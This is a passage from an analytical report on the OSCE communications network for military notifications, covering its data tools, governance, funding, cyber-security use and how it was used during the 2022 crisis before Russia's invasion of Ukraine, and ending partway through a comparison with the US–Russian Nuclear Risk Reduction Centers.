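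Analysis of the exchanged military information lagged behind. The CPC has to report on this information to the participating States, and for years its staff did so with Excel spreadsheets. The OSCE planned to replace the spreadsheets with iMARS, a database that would cover the Vienna Document 2011 and several other yearly exchanges, including those on small arms, landmines and arms transfers. It described iMARS as a plan with a working prototype, but by December 2021 it was seeking a company to maintain the system, so iMARS was probably in use by then.

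The plan allowed only authorised OSCE staff to use iMARS. The OSCE may have widened access since it wrote the plan. If it has not, a defence ministry cannot look up a neighbour's artillery holdings since 1992 in iMARS. It has to wait for the CPC's reports or build its own database from the submissions it has received. A large ministry can build one more easily than a small one. Opening iMARS to all 57 governments would reduce that difference, but it would also give many more people access to a single system that holds everyone's data.

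### When the text changes

A format depends on the text of an agreement. If states agree to report something new, they need a field for it, and the commitment is awkward to carry out until they have one.

The 2011 version of the Vienna Document took effect on 1 December 2011, and the first annual exchange under it was due on 15 December. The FSC did not adopt notification formats for the new version until 30 May 2012, in the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011 Notification Formats* (2012). States probably used the previous version's formats for that first exchange, which would have caused few problems except where the text had changed. There, they would have needed free text or an informal arrangement.

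The same gap can open whenever the states amend the document, because the software cannot change as quickly as the rules. According to the OSCE, an amendment takes effect on the day the FSC adopts it, unless the decision says otherwise, and immediately replaces any equivalent rule.

The list of land equipment in the 1999 version has no separate category for drones. If the states agreed to add one, they would first have to define a drone precisely enough to separate a long-range armed aircraft from a small quadcopter. They would then add the field to each format that lists equipment, in all six languages. The company maintaining the applications would change and test INA, ADS and iMARS. About 150 stations would need the new version of INA, and governments with their own databases would have to adapt those as well.

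The 1999 rules provide for some of this. The Communications Group advises on how a format change will affect the notification software, but it does not decide when the change takes effect. The simplest precaution would be for the FSC to set a starting date several months after it adopts an amendment, as the rule on entry into force allows. But states eager to show progress might not want to wait, and a rule about urgent messages might be worth introducing before the software is ready.

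Changes also interrupt the historical record. If states split the field for armoured combat vehicles into two, an analyst can add the two together and continue the old series. A new definition causes more trouble, because if some vehicles no longer count, a brigade's total may fall from 430 to 380 even though it has the same vehicles as before. The analysis software would need a record of which definition applied each year, and even then it could not recalculate the old figures without more detail than the states had submitted. States declaring AI chips would face this problem often, since new models appear every year.

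### What the software cannot check

Software can check the figures in a submission against each other. Under the American reading of the rules, a formation reports its total equipment, including what it holds outside its subordinate units. Suppose three brigades report 44, 44 and 30 tanks, and the division above them reports 112. The brigades' figures add up to 118, so at least one of the four figures is wrong. If the division reported 130, there would be no contradiction, because the other 12 tanks could belong to it directly.

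Even these checks need exceptions. For example, states do not have to report the peacetime strength of air defence aviation units, so a program that treated every blank field as an error would wrongly flag those entries.

Other states cannot check some entries from the submission alone. In the American manual, a unit is active if it has more than 15 per cent of its authorised wartime personnel, but the data listed for each unit include its peacetime strength and not its wartime strength. If a state reports a unit with 500 soldiers as inactive, the others cannot tell whether it should be active unless they know its wartime strength from another source.

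States may also count differently in good faith. The United States leaves out museum pieces, vehicles on static display and hulks used as targets on firing ranges. It includes only forces permanently assigned to the zone, so on a strict reading a brigade that visits Europe for nine months would not appear in its annual data. It also holds that each state decides for itself whether a weapon is a new type. If two countries each have 100 tanks in service and 20 in museums, one may report 100 and the other 120. Both numbers fit the data format, and a program comparing them would show the second country as stronger. Only an agreed definition or a conversation between the two defence ministries would reveal the mistake.

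A deliberately false number is harder still to find. If Sweden brought 12,000 of its own soldiers to Birch 27 instead of the 8,200 it declared, the figures in its notification would still add up. Invented figures may be more consistent than honest ones, because the person inventing them can make them agree. The errors that software finds will mostly be honest mistakes. Software also has nothing to check if a state never sends a notification. An exercise of 8,900 troops needs no notice, so the network cannot distinguish it from an exercise of 12,000 that a state has chosen to hide.

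Comparing many years of data can still help governments decide where to look. If a brigade's declared tanks fall from 58 to none while its headquarters, personnel and armoured vehicles stay the same, the state may have sent the tanks for repair, given them away or moved them to a place it does not want to disclose. An analyst who notices the change can ask about it or propose that brigade for a visit.

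An often-cited definition of confidence building, according to *Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in the New Europe* (Lachowski 2004), is "the communication of credible evidence of the absence of feared threats". Formats and software help states communicate the evidence, but its credibility has to come largely from visits, and the annual data determine how many of those a state must accept. Under the American manual's interpretation, a state must accept one evaluation visit a year for every 60 units it declares, up to a maximum of 15. A state with 240 units would have to accept four visits, but if it left 60 units out of its submission, it would hide them and also avoid one visit. Even if it declares every unit, its neighbours can use these visits to check only about one in sixty each year.

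## Who runs the network, who pays and how new uses are added

For about ten years the Dutch foreign ministry ran the central server from The Hague as a service to the other states. During that period, in October 1999, the FSC adopted the network's present rules. They set out who makes decisions about the network and who pays for it, and left most of the daily work to the Dutch.

### Who decides

The FSC has the final say over how the network is managed. Its members are diplomats, and few of them know much about running a computer network, so the OSCE rules assign most of the technical work to the Communications Group, which is made up of experts from the national delegations. The group meets three times a year, or more often if necessary. It oversees operations, reviews the operating procedures every year, works out security measures and prepares the FSC's decisions.

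The 1999 rules gave the CPC only minor tasks: keeping an archive of reference documents, forwarding messages to unconnected states and sending out yearly bills. It now operates the whole network and chairs the Communications Group, so it organises the meetings at which national experts check its work. This is convenient because the chair knows the system well, but it could make awkward questions easier to put off. A delegation that is unhappy with the answers can still take the matter to the FSC.

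The parties to the CFE and Open Skies treaties have their own bodies in Vienna, the Joint Consultative Group and the Open Skies Consultative Commission. The FSC has to coordinate with both on network security and on changes to the technical requirements, because a badly planned change could block treaty notifications.

Coordination does not give these bodies a veto, but every party to either treaty also has a seat in the FSC, where it can block changes. States that belong to neither treaty can do the same. Ireland, for example, could block an upgrade that all the treaty parties wanted. The FSC decisions on the network's modernisation don't record any state doing this. Still, when parties to a smaller agreement use a larger organisation's network, they depend on the consent of governments with no stake in that agreement.

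The FSC cannot approve spending. It asks the Secretary General to submit a budget request, and the Permanent Council, the OSCE's main regular decision-making body, has to approve it. Both bodies work by consensus, so every participating State has to agree twice to an upgrade that needs new money.

### Who pays

The 1999 rules divide the costs as follows.

| Cost | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Buying, running, maintaining and improving the central server | All participating States, in the proportions of the OSCE's scale of contributions |
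| Buying, installing, running and maintaining an end-user station | The state that uses it |
| Training staff | The state that employs them |
| Sending messages from a station to the central server | The state that owns the station |
| Forwarding messages from the server to the addressees | Each state, through a yearly bill from the CPC |

The scale of contributions sets the percentage of the bill that each state pays. Large, rich states pay the highest percentages, so the United States pays much more than Malta towards the same server.

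The shared part is cheap. The OSCE's *Decision No. 431* (2001) lists €150,700 for the network in 2001, less than 0.1 per cent of the total budget of €197.7 million. For 2002 the figure was €381,500, according to the OSCE's *Beschluss Nr. 491* (2002). The increase probably covers staff and hosting that the Dutch had previously provided. Split evenly among the 55 participating States of the time, the 2002 figure comes to about €6,900 each.

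Governments probably spend far more than that at home. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one desk around the clock takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness. A large defence ministry can give the job to duty officers it already employs, but a small foreign ministry may have nobody in the building at night. This may be one reason only about two-thirds of the participating States had connected by the time of the *OSCE Yearbook 2002* (2003).

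The rules appear to make the sender pay for forwarding messages, in which case a state that informed everyone about an exercise paid more than one that informed only its neighbours. In 2001 the Dutch telephone company KPN billed the network's managers for forwarding, and the OSCE passed on each state's share. The amounts were probably small, but the charge worked against the openness that the network was meant to support. An internet connection usually costs the same however many messages it carries, so the problem has probably faded since the network moved to the internet.

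### The handover from The Hague to Vienna

The states had been trying to modernise the network since 1998. In April 2000 their technical experts recommended using the internet, and in June the FSC told them to design an internet-based system but left open whether to use public or private internet technology. The OSCE's *Décision No 6/00* (2000) required the new system to reach every participating State, work with the existing stations and notification software, and show both when a message arrived and when someone read it. The states had still not carried out this decision when the Dutch withdrew from running the server in the summer of 2001.

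The FSC thanked the Netherlands for a decade of work but gave no reason for the withdrawal in its decision to move the server. The 1999 rules set no notice period for the host and named no successor, so the states had to improvise.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 June 2001 | The FSC decides to move the server to a company in Vienna and requests €350,000 |
| 30 June 2001 | Deadline for negotiating the details with the company |
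| 1 July 2001 | The Dutch service is due to end |
| 19 July 2001 | The Permanent Council approves the €350,000 |
| 1 October 2001 | Deadline for setting up a two-person management team in the Secretariat |
| 19 June 2002 | The FSC extends the temporary arrangement |
| 10 July 2002 | The FSC chooses a permanent replacement and requests €120,000 |
| 25 July 2002 | The Permanent Council approves money for modernisation |

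The new team could start as late as three months after the Dutch were due to leave, and the Permanent Council approved the money 18 days after that date. Someone had to look after the server in the meantime, and the FSC asked the Dutch team to train its successors, so some of the Dutch staff may have stayed on for a while. The company in Vienna probably took over roughly on time, because the FSC had limited the arrangement to one year and the OSCE's *Решение No.8/02* (2002) says the company's contract was running out by the following June. None of these decisions mentions an interruption, but this is weak evidence because such documents seldom record technical faults.

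The FSC also tied the arrangement to its plans for a new system, by having it take effect when negotiations on the second phase of modernisation resumed. This implies that those talks had stalled. Some governments may have feared that a temporary fix would remove the pressure to agree on a permanent one. That fear would have been reasonable, because the FSC extended the one-year arrangement several times.

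The €350,000 was more than twice what the OSCE had budgeted for the network that year, though less than 0.2% of its total budget. Governments still negotiated over when they would have to pay. In a statement attached to the OSCE's *Decision No. 434* (2001), the Permanent Council's chair said the Secretariat had assured governments that it could find the money within existing resources and that, otherwise, it would not bill them before the end of December.

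The money for modernisation came from savings too. In the OSCE's *Decision No. 492* (2002), the Permanent Council approved a supplementary budget, funded by money released in the mid-year budget review. The decision did not state the sum, which was presumably the €120,000 that the FSC had requested. According to the OSCE figures, the review released €2,056,600. Three-quarters came from the OSCE's mission in Skopje, mainly from police training and development, and most of the rest came from Kosovo.

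On the same day, the Permanent Council took €15,800 from the network's ordinary budget for 2002. It gave €9,300 of this to the FSC's support unit, and the rest helped pay for extra election observation and related assistance. The cut of about four per cent was unlikely to do much damage, but it shows that the network's budget was not protected even during an upgrade.

The handover and the upgrade took up a lot of diplomats' time. The OSCE annual report for 2002 mentions an "unprecedented number of decisions" on political oversight of the network. According to the Yearbook, the network received internet-based technology during 2002 after "lengthy negotiations" in the Communications Group. That probably refers to the choice of system or an early stage of installation, because the FSC was still planning the changeover in November. The Yearbook expresses the hope that the new technology would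 persuade more states to connect. About 37 states were connected in 2002 and 48 by 2004, although lower costs may not have been the only reason for the increase.

The FSC gave the Secretariat permanent responsibility for running the new system in July 2002. The servers may still be in a company's building, since the OSCE's *Planned Major Requirements 2016* includes a five-year contract for "Server Housing and Internet Services" for the CPC.

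The Dutch withdrawal was an easy test in some ways, because the Netherlands was friendly and willing to hand over its knowledge. A host that left during a dispute might refuse to train anyone or to release the server. Even with Dutch help, the decision of 20 June needed consensus, so one state could have delayed it for two weeks and left the FSC with no agreed replacement on the day the Dutch service was due to end.

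### Four years without an approved budget

The need for consensus became a much larger problem after 2021. The OSCE's budget for that year was just over €138 million, and the participating States did not agree on another until 19 March 2026. Several of them had vetoed a new budget, according to the journalist Stephanie Liechtenstein (2026) in *OSCE adopts annual budget for 2026 after five-year gridlock*. In the meantime the organisation ran on monthly allotments at the 2021 level, which bought less each year as prices rose.

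The OSCE could still approve extra spending, as when the Permanent Council authorised an additional €578,100 for 2024 "on an exceptional basis". But every exception also needed the agreement of all 57 states, so it was easier to keep an existing service running than to start a new one.

In 2025 the United States threatened to leave the OSCE and demanded a budget cut of more than 10 per cent. The 2026 budget was €15 million, or around 10 per cent, below the 2021 level, according to diplomats cited in The Star's *OSCE nations agree on first budget in five years* (2026). In November 2026 the states agreed on €123 million for 2027, according to Vindobona's *Agreement Reached Just Before the Summit* (2026). The 2026 cuts eliminated more than a hundred posts, and the 2027 agreement included a temporary pay freeze.

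There is no public evidence that the deadlock harmed the network. Vindobona reports that the lack of money endangered day-to-day work in IT, infrastructure and meeting support, but does not mention the network. The OSCE still describes the network as highly reliable and available around the clock. But organisations usually praise their own systems, and this description would not reveal a postponed upgrade or an unfilled post.

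If the deadlock caused harm, it was most likely through delay. The CPC could have kept old servers longer or put off software improvements. Losing even one specialist would also matter if the team is still as small as it was in 2001. But the deadlock did not affect the stations in the capitals, because each government pays for its own. The timing of the five-year software contract may also have helped, because the OSCE advertised it just before the deadlock began and probably did not have to replace it until the deadlock was over.

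Consensus also makes the network hard to abolish. A government that wanted to repeal the 1999 rules would need all the others to agree, including those that rely on the network most.

### Adding cyber security

The 1999 rules allow states to use the network for "other OSCE-related matters" as well as arms control. Cyber security is the best-documented example. In 2012 the Permanent Council set up a working group to reduce the risk that a cyber-attack, or a mistaken belief about who was behind one, would lead to conflict. The group's work led to eleven confidence-building measures in December 2013 and five more in March 2016, according to the OSCE's *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security*. All 57 states made a political commitment to these measures, but the measures are not legally binding and states can choose whether to carry them out.

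Two of the 2013 measures concern communication. Under measure 8, each state names a contact point for cyber security, updates the contact details every year and reports any change within 30 days. Measure 10 invites states to exchange views through OSCE channels, including the network, "subject to the relevant OSCE decision". The Permanent Council had adopted the measures, but the FSC had to approve the new use because it was responsible for the network.

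The FSC did so on 19 July 2017, more than three and a half years later, in the OSCE's *Decision No. 5/17* (2017). It relied on the clause about other OSCE-related matters to approve the use of the network for cyber security once governments had named contact points for cyber notifications, and it gave the technical work to the Communications Group. The same 57 governments sit in the FSC and the Permanent Council, so a difference in membership can't explain the delay. Some governments may have seen little urgency while contact points were still missing, or may have objected to opening a military channel to other agencies.

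The technical change was probably simpler than the political one. Cyber messages use the same application as arms control notifications, so a cyber agency needs a station but not a separate network. Under the cost rules, its government pays for the station.

If attackers disabled a Polish electricity company's computers and the attack appeared to come from servers in Kazakhstan, the Polish cyber agency could use the network to ask its counterpart in Astana to examine those servers. The message would not pass through ordinary e-mail, which the attackers might be reading. But Kazakhstan would have no 48-hour deadline like the one in the Vienna Document, and could decide not to answer.

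States also exchange information on cyber security every year, but this does not depend on the network. Under practical rules reprinted by the OSCE (2016), states submit this information in English, or in another official language with an English translation, and the OSCE circulates it through its ordinary document distribution system. Governments can ask questions about the submissions in meetings, by e-mail or on a discussion forum. States also post their cyber strategies and contact details on a restricted OSCE website. The network is therefore mainly useful for direct messages between governments, especially urgent or sensitive ones.

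The OSCE's Secretariat runs "communication checks" to test whether the contact points respond. Officials may have to answer a simple question or work through an invented incident with colleagues in other countries. A 2023 OSCE booklet dates the first check to November, apparently of 2016. The FSC had not yet approved the network for cyber messages, so that check presumably used e-mail or the telephone. The booklet does not specify the channel used for later checks, so a successful check is not evidence that officials can use the network in an emergency.

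By 2023, 56 of the 57 participating States (98 per cent) had named a contact point. The booklet also reports that the share of states carrying out the measures rose from 61 per cent in 2015 to 98 per cent in 2022, but this includes any state that carries out at least one of the sixteen measures, and naming a contact point is enough to qualify.

The OSCE has not published a count of cyber messages sent over the network, so it is hard to tell how much difference the new use has made. *Strengthening the Work of the Confidence-Building Measure 8 Point of Contact*, the OSCE's page for a project to support the contact points, suggests that contact between them is limited. It describes them as having "significant untapped potential", and the project aims to turn a directory into an active community. In June 2026, 63 representatives from 41 states met in Vienna and discussed, among other things,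 how to develop and use the network further. Germany, the Netherlands and the United States funded the meeting through the same project, which is due to end on 31 December 2026.

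## What the network did when states stopped cooperating

Between 1992 and 2012, states carried out roughly 135 inspections and evaluation visits a year. Each needed a request and a reply, so visits alone generated at least 270 messages a year. The total must have been higher, because states also sent exercise notices, annual force data and treaty notifications. In its annual reports for 2022 to 2024, the OSCE describes the rate of military information exchange only as "high" and does not count late or missing submissions.

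The visits brought rival armies into contact even after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. In September 2017 foreign observers watched Dragon-17, an exercise in eastern Poland, where a Russian representative asked a US Army captain questions, according to the OSCE. Germany had shown visitors one of its air bases that May. Russia was one of three states that chaired the FSC that year, and the forum held 19 "security dialogues", each a discussion of a military topic with guest speakers.

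The forum's work later declined much faster than the exchange of data. In 2024 it scheduled twelve security dialogues and held nine, according to the OSCE's *Annual Report 2024* (2026). One participating State, presumably Russia although the OSCE does not name it, regularly blocked even meetings with only standing items on the agenda. Many of the yearly meetings on military commitments did not take place. Yet military information exchange "remained at a high rate".

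The consensus rule explains much of this difference. It lets a single government stop a meeting by rejecting its agenda, but governments can send notifications without each other's approval.

### The requests of 2021 and 2022

Under the Vienna Document's procedure for unusual military activities, a state has 48 hours to reply to another state's concerns. If the state that raised them is still worried after that, it can call a meeting between the two, and any other interested government may attend. Either of the two states can then ask for a joint meeting of the FSC and the Permanent Council, where all 57 states can recommend ways to calm the situation.

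In the spring of 2021 Russia moved tens of thousands of troops towards Ukraine and into Crimea. Many states tried to use the procedure that April, according to the Arms Control Association. Ukraine called a meeting for 10 April, but Russia did not attend. On 22 April Russia's defence minister announced that the troops would return to their bases. Many did, but they left much of their equipment behind.

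The Arms Control Association also mentions attempts in December 2021, when the troops had returned. States invoked the procedure twice in February 2022, according to the OSCE's *Annual Report 2022* (2026), and one of these cases was Ukraine's request to Russia.

| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 February | Ukraine asks Russia to explain its military activity near the border and in Crimea |
| 13 February | Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, says that Russia has not answered and asks for a meeting within 48 hours |
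| 14 February | The OSCE's Secretary General issues a formal early warning, the third in the organisation's history |
| 18 February | The FSC and the Permanent Council hold a joint meeting |
| 24 February | Russia invades Ukraine |

Russia did not attend the meeting Ukraine had requested or the joint meeting on 18 February. At the joint meeting, the American ambassador, Michael Carpenter, said that Russia probably had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine, up from about 100,000 on 30 January. Other delegations recommended ways to stabilise the situation and halt the military activities, but their recommendations could not bind Russia.

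The other request appears to have come from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which were worried about Belarus's exercise with Russian troops. The OSCE counts two requests and two joint meetings, so Belarus's answer probably did not satisfy the Baltic states. Belarus's foreign minister said publicly that no Russian soldier would remain after the exercise, which was due to end on 20 February. Belarus extended it that day, and four days later Russian troops attacked Ukraine from Belarusian territory.

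### Which traffic ended, and when

The traffic stopped in stages over more than fifteen years. Russia suspended the CFE Treaty in December 2007 and stopped sending data under it. NATO members kept sending Russia their data for almost four more years, and stopped in November 2011 after what Dunay (2017), in *Arms Control Arrangements under the Aegis of the OSCE*, calls "a long period of hesitation".

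Inspections under the Vienna Document stopped before the data exchange did. From 2020 many states stopped hosting inspections, citing the COVID-19 pandemic, but continued to exchange data electronically. Russia stopped applying the inspection rules altogether in January 2022, also citing COVID-19, according to *From crisis to strategy* (Graef, 2025). Its troops were massing near Ukraine at the time, when an inspection would have been most useful. EU and NATO members have since ruled out inspections in Russia and Belarus under a policy of "no business as usual".

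Graef adds that Russia and Ukraine have both left the annual exchange since January 2022, but gives no date. The exchange due on 15 December 2022 was the first after the invasion, so it was probably the first that either of them missed. Ukraine had an obvious reason to stop, because the annual data include the normal location of each headquarters and Russia was firing missiles at Ukrainian bases.

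| Date | What ended |
|---|---|
| December 2007 | Russia's data and inspections under the CFE Treaty |
| November 2011 | CFE data from NATO members to Russia |
| From 2020 | Many states' hosting of Vienna Document inspections |
| November 2020 | American participation in Open Skies |
| December 2021 | Russian participation in Open Skies |
| January 2022 | Russia's application of the Vienna Document inspection rules |
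| After January 2022, probably that December | Annual Vienna Document data from Russia and Ukraine |
| November 2023 | Russia's membership of the CFE Treaty, and NATO members' implementation of it |
| May 2024 | Belarus's implementation of the CFE Treaty |

Graef dates Russia's withdrawal from the CFE Treaty to May 2023, when Russia completed its domestic decision to leave. The withdrawal took effect that November because the treaty requires 150 days' notice. It made little difference to the network, since Russia had by then sent no data under the treaty for almost sixteen years.

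The gaps in the Vienna Document data had also spread beyond the two countries at war. The OSCE reported that in both 2023 and 2024, some states sent no military information, or withheld it from some of the others, because of Russia's war. It does not name these states, but those that sent their data selectively were most likely supporters of Ukraine that left out Russia and perhaps Belarus. This is easy to do on the network because the sender chooses who receives each message.

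Withholding data from one state is harder when all of them share a database. At the end of 2022 the OSCE gave all participating States access to iMARS, the application for analysing exchanged information, which it had once planned to reserve for its own staff. Russia could then search other governments' declarations even if it no longer made any itself. A state that doesn't want Russia to see its new figures therefore has to stop sending them to Russia and also needs iMARS to hide them. The OSCE does not say in its annual reports whether the software can do that.

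There is no public list of the states that still submit in 2026. The OSCE's description of the 2024 exchange suggests that most states submitted that year. Neither Russia nor Ukraine had returned to the exchange by March 2025, when Graef wrote, and the war was still going on in June 2026.

Russia is probably still connected, though the OSCE does not confirm this either. The OSCE says the network reaches "almost all" of the 57 capitals, without naming the exceptions. No FSC decision to disconnect Russia is publicly known, and Russia could have blocked one. Russia could switch off its own stations, but it would then stop receiving messages from the states that still write to it.

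### Silence, falsehood and broken links

The network can fail because equipment breaks, a state sends nothing, or a state sends false information. These failures need different remedies, and better equipment helps only with the first.

There is no public evidence that the network broke down when it was needed. The best evidence that it worked comes from the requests sent to Russia in February 2022. If they had not arrived, Russia could have given that as its reason for not answering, and it does not seem to have done so. The CPC also used the network in 2022 to carry military and cyber information. Belarus took its turn that year as chair of the FSC, a post that rotates alphabetically.

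By far the most common failure in the record is that a state does not reply or does not send its data. Russia did not answer Ukraine, left the annual exchange and stopped accepting inspectors. Other states then held back some or all of their own data. Under the Vienna Document, a state that misses the annual exchange is supposed to explain why and say when it will submit. That rule works for a ministry that is running late, but a government that has decided to stop can ignore the request for an explanation too.

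The annual exchange at least makes a missing submission easy to notice. Every state owes one by 15 December, so the others know on the 16th whose is missing. They have no list of expected exercise notices, so the absence of a notice may mean that there was no exercise, that it was below the threshold, or that the state hid it.

It is harder to establish that a state gave false information, because that requires knowing the correct information. The clearest suspected case is Zapad-2017, an exercise that Russia and Belarus held in the same month as Dragon-17. The Vienna Document requires a state to invite observers when an exercise involves 13,000 troops or more, and the two countries declared about 12,700. Dunay, who worked at a security studies centre in Germany, writes that Russia's figures seemed "deliberately reduced" to stay below the threshold. He also thinks Western experts would have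 had difficulty supporting their claim that it was the largest exercise since the Cold War. Belarus voluntarily invited observers from seven countries to the part on its territory, but the exercise as a whole was not open to full observation under the Vienna Document, which made the declared total harder to check.

In 2017 Dunay judged that the number and significance of violations gave no cause for large strategic concern. Inspections stopped after that, and a state that has understated its forces since then has run much less risk of being caught. Few falsehoods have been proven in recent years, but this may be due more to the lack of inspections than to honesty.

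### Did notification help?

The simplest argument against the network is that it prevented no war. In February 2022 states completed every step of its most urgent procedure, and Russia invaded six days after the joint meeting on Ukraine. States had also used the procedure three times in the run-up to the 2008 war in Georgia. Dunay says the Vienna Document has a "fair-weather character", meaning that it still applies during conflicts but has little effect.

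Some experts judge the OSCE as a whole in similar terms. In June 2022, *Russia's War Against Ukraine* (Friesendorf and Wolff, 2022) collected twenty short papers on the OSCE's future. In it, Oleksiy Semeniy argued that the organisation had largely failed in Ukraine. Wolfgang Zellner replied in effect that Europe needed it to keep enemies talking during a long period of instability. They disagree mainly about diplomacy and field missions, so their debate bears only indirectly on a notification system.

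Judging such a system by the number of wars is a harsh test. The Vienna Document guards against false alarms, but Ukraine had good reason for alarm in 2022. Russia was preparing to attack, and an honest explanation from Russia would have confirmed it. Helga Maria Schmid, then the OSCE's Secretary General, wrote in her contribution to *The OSCE Forum for Security Co-operation (FSC)* (Simonet, 2022) that the states had already agreed on measures for de-escalation but needed the political will to apply them in good faith.

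The procedure's successes would also be hard to see. If inspectors visit an exercise and find what the notice described, no record will show whether the visit helped prevent a war. A count of failures is therefore misleading, but supporters also cannot point to many wars that the procedure averted.

Supporters can argue instead that a refusal is useful. When a state ignores a request that all the others can see, its silence is evidence about its intentions, and the request can go to a collective meeting. I think the silence is weaker evidence than it first seems, because Russia also stayed away in April 2021 and did not invade that spring.

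Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the troops on its border will invade. It expects a state planning an invasion to refuse an explanation 95 per cent of the time, and a state that only wants to apply pressure to refuse 80 per cent of the time. After a refusal, the government should raise its estimate to about 34 per cent:

(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) ≈ 0.34

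Under the same assumptions, a proper explanation would lower the estimate to about 10 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why an answer can be more informative than a refusal. If bluffing states refuse almost as often as states about to attack, a refusal does little to distinguish them.

By the time Russia failed to answer, governments also had stronger evidence from other sources. The United States was publishing estimates of Russian troop numbers. In the week before the invasion, the OSCE's own monitors in Ukraine saw three times as many banned heavy weapons near the front line as before. A government that doubted both sources might have learned something from Russia's absence in Vienna, but most probably didn't need that extra evidence.

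The refusal may have mattered more as a record. Russia could not later claim that nobody had asked for an explanation, or that it had offered one and its neighbours had ignored it. The record could influence a government deciding whom to blame, even if it does nothing to stop an attack.

The argument about collective procedures holds up better. The states held two joint meetings in February 2022 without Russia, whereas an ordinary FSC meeting might have stalled over its agenda. But the joint meetings could only make recommendations, and they did not include the state whose troops mattered most.

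The early warning of 14 February had a more practical effect. According to the OSCE, it helped the organisation prepare to evacuate its monitoring mission in Ukraine, which had about 800 international staff. The request procedure was not solely responsible, since the Secretary General issued the warning before the joint meeting on Ukraine and the CPC had its own analysis of the danger. According to Graef, states have not used the procedure since the invasion. By then, asking Russia about unusual military activity in Ukraine would have served little purpose.

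The annual data may have helped more than the urgent requests, although this is difficult to prove. Years of declarations give the normal location and equipment of each brigade. An analyst who sees an empty base in a satellite photograph can use the declarations to work out which unit has left and how many tanks it probably took. Russia had sent these data in earlier years, so their use did not depend on Russia answering in February 2022. They become less useful each year that Russia sends no new data.

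### Proposals to revise the Vienna Document

Russia and the NATO members have wanted to modernise the document, but never at the same time. Russia made several proposals before 2014, but the United States and its allies showed little interest, mainly because Russia had suspended the CFE Treaty. Later in the decade NATO members became more willing. Russia then withdrew its proposals and said that NATO would first have to give up its policy of containment.

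In March 2025 Graef recommended that the OSCE's past, present and future chairs prepare a common agenda on arms control and military transparency for 2025 and 2026. He wanted states to reconsider which exercises require notice and observers, and to take account of drones and long-range precision weapons. The present thresholds are poorly suited to these weapons, because a drone unit of a few hundred soldiers could do great damage and still fall far below the 9,000 troops that trigger a notice. Lower thresholds would help, but they would produce many more notices, and states would have to agree on what to count.

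Graef also recommended more direct contact between armed forces to keep incidents from escalating. He suggested that EU and NATO members might have to reconsider their "no business as usual" policy to allow this, since it now limits their communication with Russia and Belarus.

Secretary General Sinirlioğlu presented a five-point plan in June 2026, according to Vindobona. Three of its points would change what states tell each other:

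- States would be open about their offensive capabilities, with less emphasis on matching numbers of weapons.
- They would share a current picture of the military situation instead of exchanging old data.
- They would update the emergency and reporting rules for unforeseen troop movements.

The plan would also adapt inspections to more mobile armies and discourage military coercion and deliberate ambiguity.

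A joint picture of military forces is technically feasible. The FSC adopted a decision on electronic military information exchange in 2022, so Russia and Ukraine both accepted it in the year of the invasion. The CPC has since developed a way to update its databases of exchanged information in real time, which it planned to use from early 2025. But the databases still depend on states submitting their figures. A state that refuses to report once a year is unlikely to report every week, and sharing current troop positions in wartime would be more dangerous than sharing a forecast for 1 January.

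The OSCE could fill some gaps with information that does not come from the state concerned. Its monitoring mission in Ukraine used satellite images, drones and remote cameras. But the mission lost seven drones to jamming and gunfire in the first months of 2022, and it closed after Russia refused to extend its mandate. Commercial satellite images would be harder to obstruct, but all 57 states would have to agree to let the OSCE buy and circulate them.

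The rules on unforeseen movements have a weakness, since they currently let a state wait until the troops start a surprise exercise before announcing it. A new deadline could require details within hours. It would help most when a state was willing to reassure its neighbours but had no duty to do so quickly. It would have changed little in February 2022, when Russia ignored an existing deadline.

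Swiss foreign minister Ignazio Cassis, the OSCE's chair for 2026, expects no political realignment until the war ends but wants the organisation to prepare for one now. Amending the Vienna Document would need the consent of every participating State, including Russia and Ukraine. Smaller groups of states don't need to wait for an amendment, because the network's rules already let willing governments send each other data more often over the same equipment.

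## Bilateral centres and treaty bodies as alternatives

States can exchange sensitive data without building a network like the OSCE's. Two governments can run a private line between their capitals, as Washington and Moscow have done since 1988. A larger group can report to an international body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which keeps the data and sends inspectors to check them.

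### The line between Washington and Moscow

In 1982, US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed "crisis control centers" in Washington and Moscow to reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to the US State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1985 to have experts study the idea, and their foreign ministers signed an agreement on 15 September 1987. Each side then opened a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, the Americans in the State Department and the Soviets in the Ministry of Defence. In remarks published by the Reagan Library (1987), Reagan called the link between the centres the first new direct channel between the two capitals since the hotline of 1963.

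The hotline is for heads of government. The centres mostly exchange routine notices, such as warnings of missile tests. They have no role in managing crises, despite the name the senators originally gave them.

The 1987 agreement, which the US State Department has published as *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, specifies the equipment in great detail. The two governments used two satellite circuits, one on the international INTELSAT system and one on the Soviet STATSIONAR system, so the failure of one system would not cut the link. Both ends had fax machines of the same make and model. An encryption device mixed each message with random data from floppy disks, and each government supplied the keys to the other through its embassy. Unlike users of the OSCE network, neither government had to trust an operator in a third country, because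 nobody outside the two governments needed to hold a key.

Everything sent over the line is confidential unless both sides agree otherwise. Each side writes in its own language, and the recipient translates.

Officers at the American centre work in three eight-hour shifts, and one who reads Russian must always be on duty, according to the US State Department's *NRRC Watch Center*. They check that outgoing drafts use the right format, translate incoming messages and phone military and intelligence agencies if a message is urgent. The centre has two back-up sites, and its lines to Russia run through both satellites and undersea cables, as TIME reported in 2023.

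The centre sent its best-known message after the United States put its forces on a higher alert on 11 September 2001. Russia might have taken the alert for preparations to attack, and according to TIME, the normal military lines to Moscow had gone down when the hijacked plane hit the Pentagon. The centre told the Russian defence ministry that the alert was a response to the emergency and was not directed at Russia. The message was unrelated to any treaty and the 1987 agreement did not require it, but the agreement lets either side send other messages as a sign of good will.

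### How New START notices worked

Arms control treaties produced most of the traffic. By the end of 1988, nine months after opening, the centres had exchanged 1,800 treaty messages, almost all of them about a new treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. It had its own numbered notification formats, and every notification carried an identification code. RNC/SOA 21-0412/9 is an invented example that follows the pattern given by the US Department of Defense.

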